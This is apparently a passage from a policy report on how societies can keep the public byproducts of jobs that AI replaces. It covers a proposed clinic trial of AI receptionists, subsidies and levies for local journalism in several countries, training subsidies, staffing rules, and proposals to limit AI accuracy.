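The health service should choose one main outcome before the trial starts, since testing several makes a chance finding more likely. Preventable admissions are a good choice because hospitals record them whether or not a receptionist noticed anything.

A lottery then assigns 200 clinics to switch now and 200 to wait a year, and difference-in-differences estimates the effect on admissions. The waiting clinics should keep their usual staff and procedures, since a receptionist who knows the job is at stake may become more attentive than usual.

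The number of clinics needed depends on how much admissions vary for other reasons. If a clinic averages 100 preventable admissions a year, chance alone makes the number vary by about 10, and the change from one year to the next by about 14. Flu outbreaks, new housing and other local events add to that, so suppose the change has a standard deviation, σ, of 20%. For an effect of size d, the number of clinics in each group is

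n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/d)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d.

| Increase in admissions to detect | Clinics per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28 | 56 |
| 6% | 174 | 348 |
| 1% | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Detecting an effect of 1% takes 225 times as many clinics as an effect of 15%, because the effect is 15 times smaller and the formula squares that ratio. The number of clinics in the last row is about twice the number of general practices in England. A small trial can also be falsely reassuring. With 56 clinics, the health service would miss a real increase of 6% about four times out of five, and might then announce that AI had no significant effect on patients.

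The trial only needs to detect an effect large enough to change the decision. If AI saves each clinic $30,000 a year and each extra admission costs $5,000 in treatment and suffering, the savings are cancelled out by six extra admissions per clinic, a 6% increase. A 1% increase would cost only $5,000 per clinic, so AI would still be worthwhile. The 400 clinics are enough for this decision, but they aren't enough to find every harm, and the losses of several byproducts could each be too small to detect yet together cost more than AI saves.

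The health service should also agree on a stopping rule before anyone sees the results. With 200 clinics in each group, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

| Estimated increase after a year | Decision |
|---|---|
| Less than 2% | Introduce AI at the remaining clinics |
| 2% to 6% | Keep the second group waiting for another year |
| More than 6% | Bring receptionists back, or test a cheaper remedy such as nurses who call patients back |

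If the estimate is below 2%, the true increase is probably below 6%, even allowing for the margin of error. The rule for going ahead is strict because experienced receptionists may be hard to rehire once they have found other jobs.

A rise of 30% would be worth catching before the year ends, so someone independent should check the figures during the year. But repeated checks produce more false alarms. If ten evenly spaced checks each use the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. The early checks should therefore use a much stricter threshold.

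### False alarms

People who look for hidden benefits will usually find some, especially if they are nostalgic. Someone who misses the old receptionist may remember her kindness and forget the half-hour wait on the phone. Scott regrets the loss of many local practices but accepts that some need hardly be mourned, such as lighting fires with flint once matches were available. Few people who had to do the laundry wanted to go back to washboards after washing machines replaced them.

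Workers and firms threatened by a change also have an interest in claiming that the public depends on them. Such claims can be hard to judge, as the argument over investment research shows. In a 2021 survey by the broker Peel Hunt and the Quoted Companies Alliance, which represents smaller listed companies, 70% of institutional investors said that MiFID II had harmed small UK-listed companies. Peel Hunt earns money from such companies, and investors stood to get research without paying for it from their own profits. The problem may still be real, but ESMA found no greater loss of research at small companies than at large ones, and coverage on AIM rose slightly.

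A claim shouldn't be dismissed just because it comes from an interested party. Receptionists, for example, probably know more than anyone else about what they do for patients. A fair test is to ask them to name, in advance, an outcome that someone else records and a result that would change their minds. The firm selling the AI system should have to do the same.

Some jobs also have harmful unpriced effects. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that analysts were more optimistic when their employers earned money from trading, presumably because optimistic forecasts encourage people to buy shares. Separating the payments was partly an attempt to remove that byproduct. Receptionists can also do harm if patients delay calling because they are embarrassed to describe their symptoms to someone they may meet in the supermarket. An AI system that answers at night might get some of them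 treated sooner, so the clinic trial should measure any fall in admissions as carefully as any rise.

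## What has worked to keep a byproduct when its funding ends?

When a byproduct loses its funding, governments and donors can pay for it directly. Governments can also charge the companies that now earn the money, or require employers to keep people in the role. Each approach has kept some people in work. We know much less about whether the public still gets the same benefits, because most schemes count only jobs or articles.

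### Paying for council reporters

Since 2017 the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has paid for reporters at other companies' newspapers and websites to cover local councils. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Rethinking the BBC's Role in Local News* counts 165 jobs and more than half a million stories. The BBC spends up to about £8 million a year on this and some related services, or less than £50,000 per reporter. Any partner outlet can use the stories, so the BBC is paying for something close to the public good itself.

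*Four years on, BBC Local News Partnership is a success* reports that 150 of the reporters published 200,000 stories in three and a half years, an average of between one and two each per working day. They exposed some wrongdoing, including police staff in Gloucestershire who sold part-worn tyres from force vehicles. But a reporter who files a story or two a day has little time to go through a city's payroll.

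Most of the money for the BBC's Local Democracy Reporting Service goes to three large publishers. If one of them drops its own council reporter when the BBC provides another, the public gains nothing, and a count of stories can't show how often that happens. Independent outlets have had trouble getting a share. The latest contracts last two and a half years (Heawood, *Indie News Providers react to Local Democracy Reporting Service contracts announcement*), so an outlet that misses out has a long wait for another chance.

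New Zealand copied the scheme, with a budget of up to NZ$1.56 million for 2026. NZ On Air's *LDR Year 1 Review* found that the reporters covered a good range of subjects, but that the quantity and quality of their work varied between newsrooms. The reporters also appeared to cost more per person than their British and Canadian counterparts.

### Paying part of everyone's wages

Norway has subsidised newspapers since 1969 and Sweden since 1971, mainly small local papers and those with a stronger rival. Norway has more than 200 newspapers, or roughly one for every 25,000 people, while the United States has one for every 63,000. Subsidies don't explain all of the difference, because Norwegians were keen newspaper readers long before 1969. Subsidised papers can also still fail. The Swedish daily Arbetet went bankrupt in 2000 after decades of support.

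Three US states now pay part of journalists' wages through refundable tax credits, which a news organisation receives even if it owes less tax than the credit is worth.

| State | For each existing journalist | For each new job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $15,000 | A further $10,000 | At most $5 million a year |
| New York | Half of wages, up to $25,000 | $5,000 | At most $30 million a year |
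| California, from 2027 | $20,000 for the first five, $15,000 for the rest | $15,000 | Over $200 million expected in five years |

The Illinois terms come from state law (Illinois General Assembly, *35 ILCS 18/40-10*). New York's rates come from NewsGuild-CWA's *New York starts accepting applications to support newsroom jobs with tax credits*. The California figures come from Lathan's *Newsom signs low offering tax breaks to California local news companies* (2026) and Peck's *California invests in local news* (2026).

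Only Illinois has results so far from a tax credit for local news jobs. In 2025 it spent just over $4 million on more than 260 jobs at 55 news organisations, according to *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois* by Rebuild Local News, which helped design the law. Capitol Fax's *Illinois rolls out 4 million in tax credits to fuel local news* (2025) reports that newsrooms left 78% of the money for new jobs unclaimed. The remaining $220,000 was enough for 22 new positions, so the credit went almost entirely to jobs that already existed.

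The credit could still be good value if many of the subsidised jobs were about to disappear. By Rebuild Local News's own estimate, a reporter costs about $60,000 a year, four times the basic credit. If one in four of the subsidised jobs would otherwise have gone, the state pays as much per job saved as it would to hire a reporter directly. If it's one in twenty, each job saved costs $300,000. Illinois didn't run out of money, so it turned away few qualified newsrooms that could serve as a comparison group to estimate that share.

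Illinois's credit may have saved at least one news outlet. The co-publisher of the Ford County Chronicle, the only news outlet in its county, told WVIK (2025), a public radio station, that the paper would have closed without the credit. Illinois paid out $4.3 million in the second year, according to Local News Initiative's *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State* (2026). Commercial radio stations claimed nearly half a million dollars of that, and commercial television stations have yet to receive anything.

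New York was slower. It set aside $90 million in 2024, but no newsroom had received any of it when Capitol News Illinois reported on the programme in 2025. Applications opened in February 2026, according to the National Newspaper Association's *Funding available to support New York newsroom jobs* (2026). Nonprofit outlets can't apply. A company can claim at most $300,000 a year for existing jobs, which is the full credit for twelve people.

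California's credit includes nonprofits and sets no limit on the number of journalists. A newsroom of five would get $100,000 a year, and a company with 100 journalists would get $1,525,000. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked for changes so that the credit doesn't subsidise hedge funds, which own several of the state's newspapers. The objection is reasonable, but a hedge fund would lose the credit for each journalist it dismissed. Dismissing someone who costs $80,000 would save it $65,000 instead of $80,000, so the credit would protect only the journalists the company was already close to keeping.

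A bigger weakness is that the credits pay the same for a sports reporter as for a council reporter. Newspapers that lost their classified advertising cut politics editors and kept sports editors, and a wage credit gives them no reason to choose differently. The BBC scheme avoids this by specifying the job. But if a state government specified which subjects to cover, it would be deciding how closely reporters watch it. California's conditions interfere less with content. According to *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism, defending a free press* (Governor of California, 2026), an outlet must publish a corrections policy, and political organisations can't control it.

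### Grants and donations

In 2018 New Jersey created the Civic Information Consortium, an independent nonprofit that gives grants to local news projects, to try to limit politicians' influence over the money. Its board, which includes members chosen by universities, can decide who gets grants but not how much money is available. The state had promised $5 million, but the first round of grants, in 2021, came to about $500,000.

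Foundations are not under that kind of political control. In 2023, Press Forward, a coalition of US foundations, promised $500 million over five years. Its first open competition drew more than 900 applicants and gave $100,000 each to 205 small newsrooms.

Donations favour cities, partly because cities have more people to share the cost. If 2% of adults give money to local news, a county with 10,000 adults has 200 donors, who would each have to give $300 a year to employ one reporter at $60,000. A city with a million adults has 20,000 donors, who could employ the same reporter for $3 each. Large foundations could correct this, but many give mainly in the city where their founder made a fortune. The places most likely to have lost their only newspaper are therefore the least able to replace it with a charity.

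### Paying for training

The largest subsidy for a byproduct of work is probably Medicare's support for training medical residents. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, began helping hospitals pay for this training in the 1960s. Congress intended the support to last only "until the community undertakes to bear such education costs in some other way". The support now costs more than $15 billion a year.

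In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents each hospital could claim payments for, but hospitals kept adding residents beyond the cap, presumably because the residents' work was worth more to them than it cost. If surgical robots and AI take over more of that work, hospitals will have less reason to train residents they aren't paid for, and the subsidy will matter more than it has for decades.

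Medicare's payments don't guarantee that residents learn much. A hospital gets the same amount for a resident who operates as for one who watches someone else control a robot. Medicare could require residents to do a substantial part of a minimum number of operations, though someone would have to check that hospitals reported this honestly.

Britain's apprenticeship levy lets employers choose what counts as training. Since 2017 employers with a wage bill above £3 million have paid 0.5% of it into a fund, which they can spend only on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy to about 340,000 in 2023–24. Stricter rules on the content of apprenticeships explain some of the fall. But many employers also used the money for people they already employed, including experienced managers on master's-level courses. In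 January 2026 the government stopped paying for most master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21.

Any similar levy on firms that replace junior lawyers or programmers with AI would need to pay specifically for beginners. Otherwise firms would probably spend it on teaching their senior staff to use AI.

### Charging the platforms

In 2021, Australia became the first country to make large technology companies bargain with news publishers. Its News Media Bargaining Code let the government send a company to binding arbitration if the company didn't reach enough deals. That threat was enough to get Google and Facebook to sign more than 30 agreements, reportedly worth about A$200 million a year in total. The public broadcaster ABC used its share to hire more than 50 journalists outside the big cities, but the code didn't require publishers to spend the money on journalism.

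The code applied only to companies that carried news. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would not renew its deals, and it could have responded to any attempt at arbitration by removing news from its services. Parliament closed this gap in August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that large search and social media companies now owe a levy of 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue whether they carry news or not. They can reduce the levy by making deals with publishers. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels $1.50 of the levy, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one cancels $2.

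Take a company with A$4 billion in Australian advertising revenue.

| How the company settles | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Pays the levy | A$100 million |
| Deals only with large publishers | A$66.7 million |
| Deals only with small and medium-sized publishers | A$50 million |

The higher rate gives the company a reason to deal with small publishers, but it also means that less money reaches journalism in total. To cancel the whole levy, a company needs at least eight deals, and no single deal can cancel more than a quarter of it. The company could therefore cancel the levy with four large deals and add four tiny ones to reach eight, unless the authorities refuse to count the tiny ones.

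Large publishers influenced these rules. Ministers had planned to lower the maximum share for any one outlet from 25% to 17%, but restored 25% after the media companies Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). Smaller outlets also benefited. Journalists based in regional areas count for 20% extra when the government distributes levy money, and outlets with revenue below A$150,000 can apply for grants, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026).

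The law in effect restores the old cross-subsidy, in which advertising pays for news, but makes it compulsory. Meta calls it a discriminatory tax with no real connection to news, and AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) quotes Meta's warning about dependence on a "government-administered subsidy regime". The charge is deliberately not tied to carrying news, because that would give companies a reason to stop carrying it.

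### Canada and Meta's withdrawal

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 had the same gap as Australia's first code, and Meta used it that summer by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The block was still in place in late November 2026. A year after it began, researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian project, found that about 30% of the local outlets that had used social media no longer posted there. Small outlets with no other way to reach readers probably suffered more than national newspapers.

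Google chose to give C$100 million a year to a nonprofit that divides the money among news organisations, mainly by how many journalists they employ, with limits on broadcasters' share. This reaches small outlets more reliably than private deals do, because Google doesn't choose who gets paid.

MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes a rumoured agreement that would let Meta bring back news without paying under the act. In return, Meta would start negotiating licences for its AI products with Canadian publishers of its choice. The rumour comes from one anonymous source, and a publishers' representative doubts it. Google's arrangement is more certain but ends in 2029. The act covers links to news, and AI answers may have replaced many of those by then. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the law for AI.

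Voluntary promises have been less dependable. In 2024 California and Google agreed to spend $175 million on local journalism over five years, but Lathan reports that they contributed $20 million in the first round.

### Licences for AI

AI companies pay some publishers for permission to use their articles. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI in 2024 was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Meta has licences with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, but none in Canada. In December 2025 Google began a trial in which it pays several publishers, including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post, for AI features in Google News.

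These are all large outlets. An AI company saves time by signing one contract for thousands of articles, and a famous publisher can afford to sue. A weekly with two reporters has few articles to license and little money for a lawsuit. It may publish the only account of a council meeting, but few people will ever ask a chatbot about that meeting, so the account is worth little to the AI company, however much it matters to the town.

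Publishers do better when they act together. In October 2026 Meta postponed new commercial terms for its use of their content after a coordinated protest, according to *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026). It then shelved the terms indefinitely, according to *Bipartisan Pressure, Legal Challenges Across Three Countries Force Meta* (Prior, 2026). That stopped Meta from changing the terms, which is easier than getting it to pay. Local papers would probably gain more from a collective licence that divides the money by the number of reporters employed, as Canada's does, than from negotiating individually.

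### Keeping people in the role by rule

A government can also forbid employers to remove people. The best evidence comes from hospital nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum number of nurses per patient in 27 public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared them with 28 other hospitals in the state. They reported in The Lancet in 2021 that the chance of a patient dying within 30 days fell by about 11% where the rule applied, and estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost.

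This shows that having enough people present can matter a great deal, and that a rule can achieve it. But hospitals pay nurses to look after patients, so it doesn't show that a staffing rule can preserve an unpaid benefit.

American railways are a less encouraging example. Diesel locomotives didn't need anyone to shovel coal, but union agreements kept firemen on them for decades. The unions argued that the fireman was a second lookout and was learning to drive the train, both byproducts of the original job. In 1963 an arbitration board allowed the railways to phase out most of these jobs, and a 1972 agreement kept the position largely to train new drivers. The railways could have paid for that training much earlier without keeping a fireman on every freight train.

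Staffing rules also get more expensive as AI gets cheaper, because the employer gives up a larger saving to keep the same byproduct. A rule worth having today may not be worth having in ten years, but few such rules require a review by a set date.

The workers with the most power to obtain a rule may not be those whose work most benefits outsiders. Dockworkers on the US East Coast can stop much of the country's trade, and their 2025 contract bars port equipment that works without any human involvement. Clinic receptionists have no such power, even if they notice which callers are seriously ill.

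A cheaper approach is to limit automation only as much as people need to stay in practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it worried that pilots relied too heavily on autopilots. Hospitals could likewise have doctors turn off AI assistance for some examinations. Passengers and patients would keep most of the benefit of automation, and pilots and doctors would still know what to do when it failed.

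### Making AI advice less accurate

The most drastic proposal comes from the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which very good AI advice leads people to stop adding to shared knowledge. As the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes the resulting policy, the government would first suspend the use of AI agents until general knowledge recovered to a safe level, and then permanently limit how accurate their advice could be.

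The people who would have used the better advice lose out. The earlier example from the model shows how large their loss could be. Suppose general knowledge starts at the level it had without AI, and a government must choose between allowing nearly perfect advice (a precision of 6) and capping its precision at 1.

| Chance of getting both the general fact and the case right | No limit | Limited accuracy |
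|---|---|---|
| First generation | 90% | 77% |
| Second | 82% | 75% |
| Third | 75% | 74% |
| Fourth | 71% | 73% |
| Long run | 50% | 73% |

With these values, the limit makes people worse off for three generations before it helps anyone. In medicine, the first generation would include patients who were misdiagnosed when an available AI system would have been right. In a field that changes as fast as programming, a generation in the model might be only a few years rather than a human lifetime. But voters would still notice the harm immediately, and they might never see the benefit.

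A limit would also be hard to enforce, since anyone could use a model from a country that has no limit. And it could be a mistake in fields where AI adds a lot to public knowledge, as it already does in mathematics. But the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative warns that public knowledge will erode unless that contribution is very strong.

In the same model, better pooling of what people learn is a remedy without that drawback. For example, a government could pay for a public archive of solved software problems and require its AI suppliers to contribute fixes, with customers' private details removed. The companies would object to helping their competitors, but that is a much smaller drawback than deliberately giving everyone worse advice.

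### Replacing the job

Korinek and Juelfs doubt that preserving jobs is the right aim in the long run. Their main evidence is that people who lose their jobs often suffer in health and family life and withdraw from others, while retirees become happier on average. Neither group is working, so much of the harm must come from how the work ended. Retirees have a respected role, and clubs and customs to support it. If this explains the difference, society could build similar institutions for everyone else, and nobody would need to do unnecessary work for company and routine.

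The comparison with retirement is imperfect because people usually choose when to retire and have savings or a pension when they do. Korinek and Juelfs also expect the change to take time, perhaps a new generation, and think governments may need to support jobs in the meantime for those who want them.

One possible rule would make companies employ a certain number of people per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. This would create jobs that people enjoy, because companies would compete to fill them at low wages. It would do little for the byproducts in this report, since a bank could meet the requirement by hiring office gardeners and still close every branch.

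Their argument is strongest for benefits that workers receive, since a lonely person can join a choir. Benefits to outsiders need someone to organise and pay for a replacement, so the decision to replace a job also creates a budget that someone can later cut.

### When the replacement loses its budget

Congress approved funding for US public broadcasting two years in advance, so that politicians couldn't cut the next year's budget over a programme they disliked. The money went through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit, which passed most of it to about 1,500 local radio and television stations. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias, Congress cancelled the $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation then shut down.

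The cut also hit stations that no one in Washington had objected to. Rural stations depended on the money most, because they had few donors. An opinion article in amNewYork, *New York wants to save local news*, predicted hundreds of job losses in New York State, which has 19 public radio stations. Foundations offered nearly $37 million in emergency help that August, about 7% of what public stations were losing each year.

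The British scheme faces similar risks. The BBC's spending on content fell by 2.7% in 2025–26, partly because there was no Olympics to cover, and S&P Global (2026) expects further cuts to its news operations. The council reporters work for other companies, which could make their funding easy to cut.

These cases show that a separate budget is vulnerable, but so was the old arrangement. Newspapers lost 71% of their classified revenue in ten years without anyone voting for it. People can at least campaign to keep a named budget. The more serious difference is that politicians can cut a budget because they object to what it pays for, whereas advertisers left newspapers because Craigslist was cheaper, not because they wanted less scrutiny of the council.

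Norway's newspaper subsidies have lasted for more than half a century under governments of both left and right. They follow published rules and go to papers of every political leaning, so most parties would hurt some of their own supporters by abolishing them.

An endowment would offer even more protection. One reporter for each of the 238 US counties that Medill counts as news deserts would cost about $14.3 million a year at $60,000 each. A fund that spends 4% of its value annually would need

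$14.3 million / 0.04 = $357 million

to pay for them permanently. That is less than public broadcasting used to receive from Congress in one year, and less than Press Forward has promised. One reporter can't cover a whole county well, and the fund's trustees might lose interest in council meetings after thirty years. But no legislature could cancel the money in an afternoon.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

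Council reporting lost the advertising that paid for it, so new funding can bring much of it back if that funding is reserved for the reporting. A fixed formula or an endowment is safer than an annual grant, and a levy on advertising is a sensible source as long as companies can't avoid it by dropping news. Where AI makes the reporting cheaper, the same money will pay for more of it.

Noticing abuse or fraud requires someone who regularly sees the people at risk, so a grant helps only if it pays for that contact. It may be cheaper to train others who still see them. If bank tellers disappear, pharmacists and home carers will still meet many of the same elderly customers. A minimum staffing rule makes sense where no one else regularly sees the people at risk, as in a children's home, and it should expire unless someone can show that it works.

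Efforts to preserve training need to start before the skilled generation retires, and funding should be tied to beginners and the practice they get. Paying to publish what people and AI systems find out is a better way to preserve shared technical knowledge than making the AI worse.

Money does little to preserve employees' power to refuse, because the employer they restrain also decides whether to hire them. The natural remedy is a law, which can, for example, require several people to approve an order to use force and make it a crime to let software approve it in their place.

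Some byproducts aren't worth keeping. If people value one at less than the lowest cost of supplying it, the public is better off without it, even if a few people miss it. Postal companies shouldn't send carriers out with no mail just to check on lonely residents when paying someone to visit those who want it costs far less. Decisions to drop a byproduct can reasonably be made quickly when they are easy to reverse. A bank that needs tellers again can hire and train them within months, but if a hospital stops training surgeons in open surgery, there may be no one left to teach it twenty years later.
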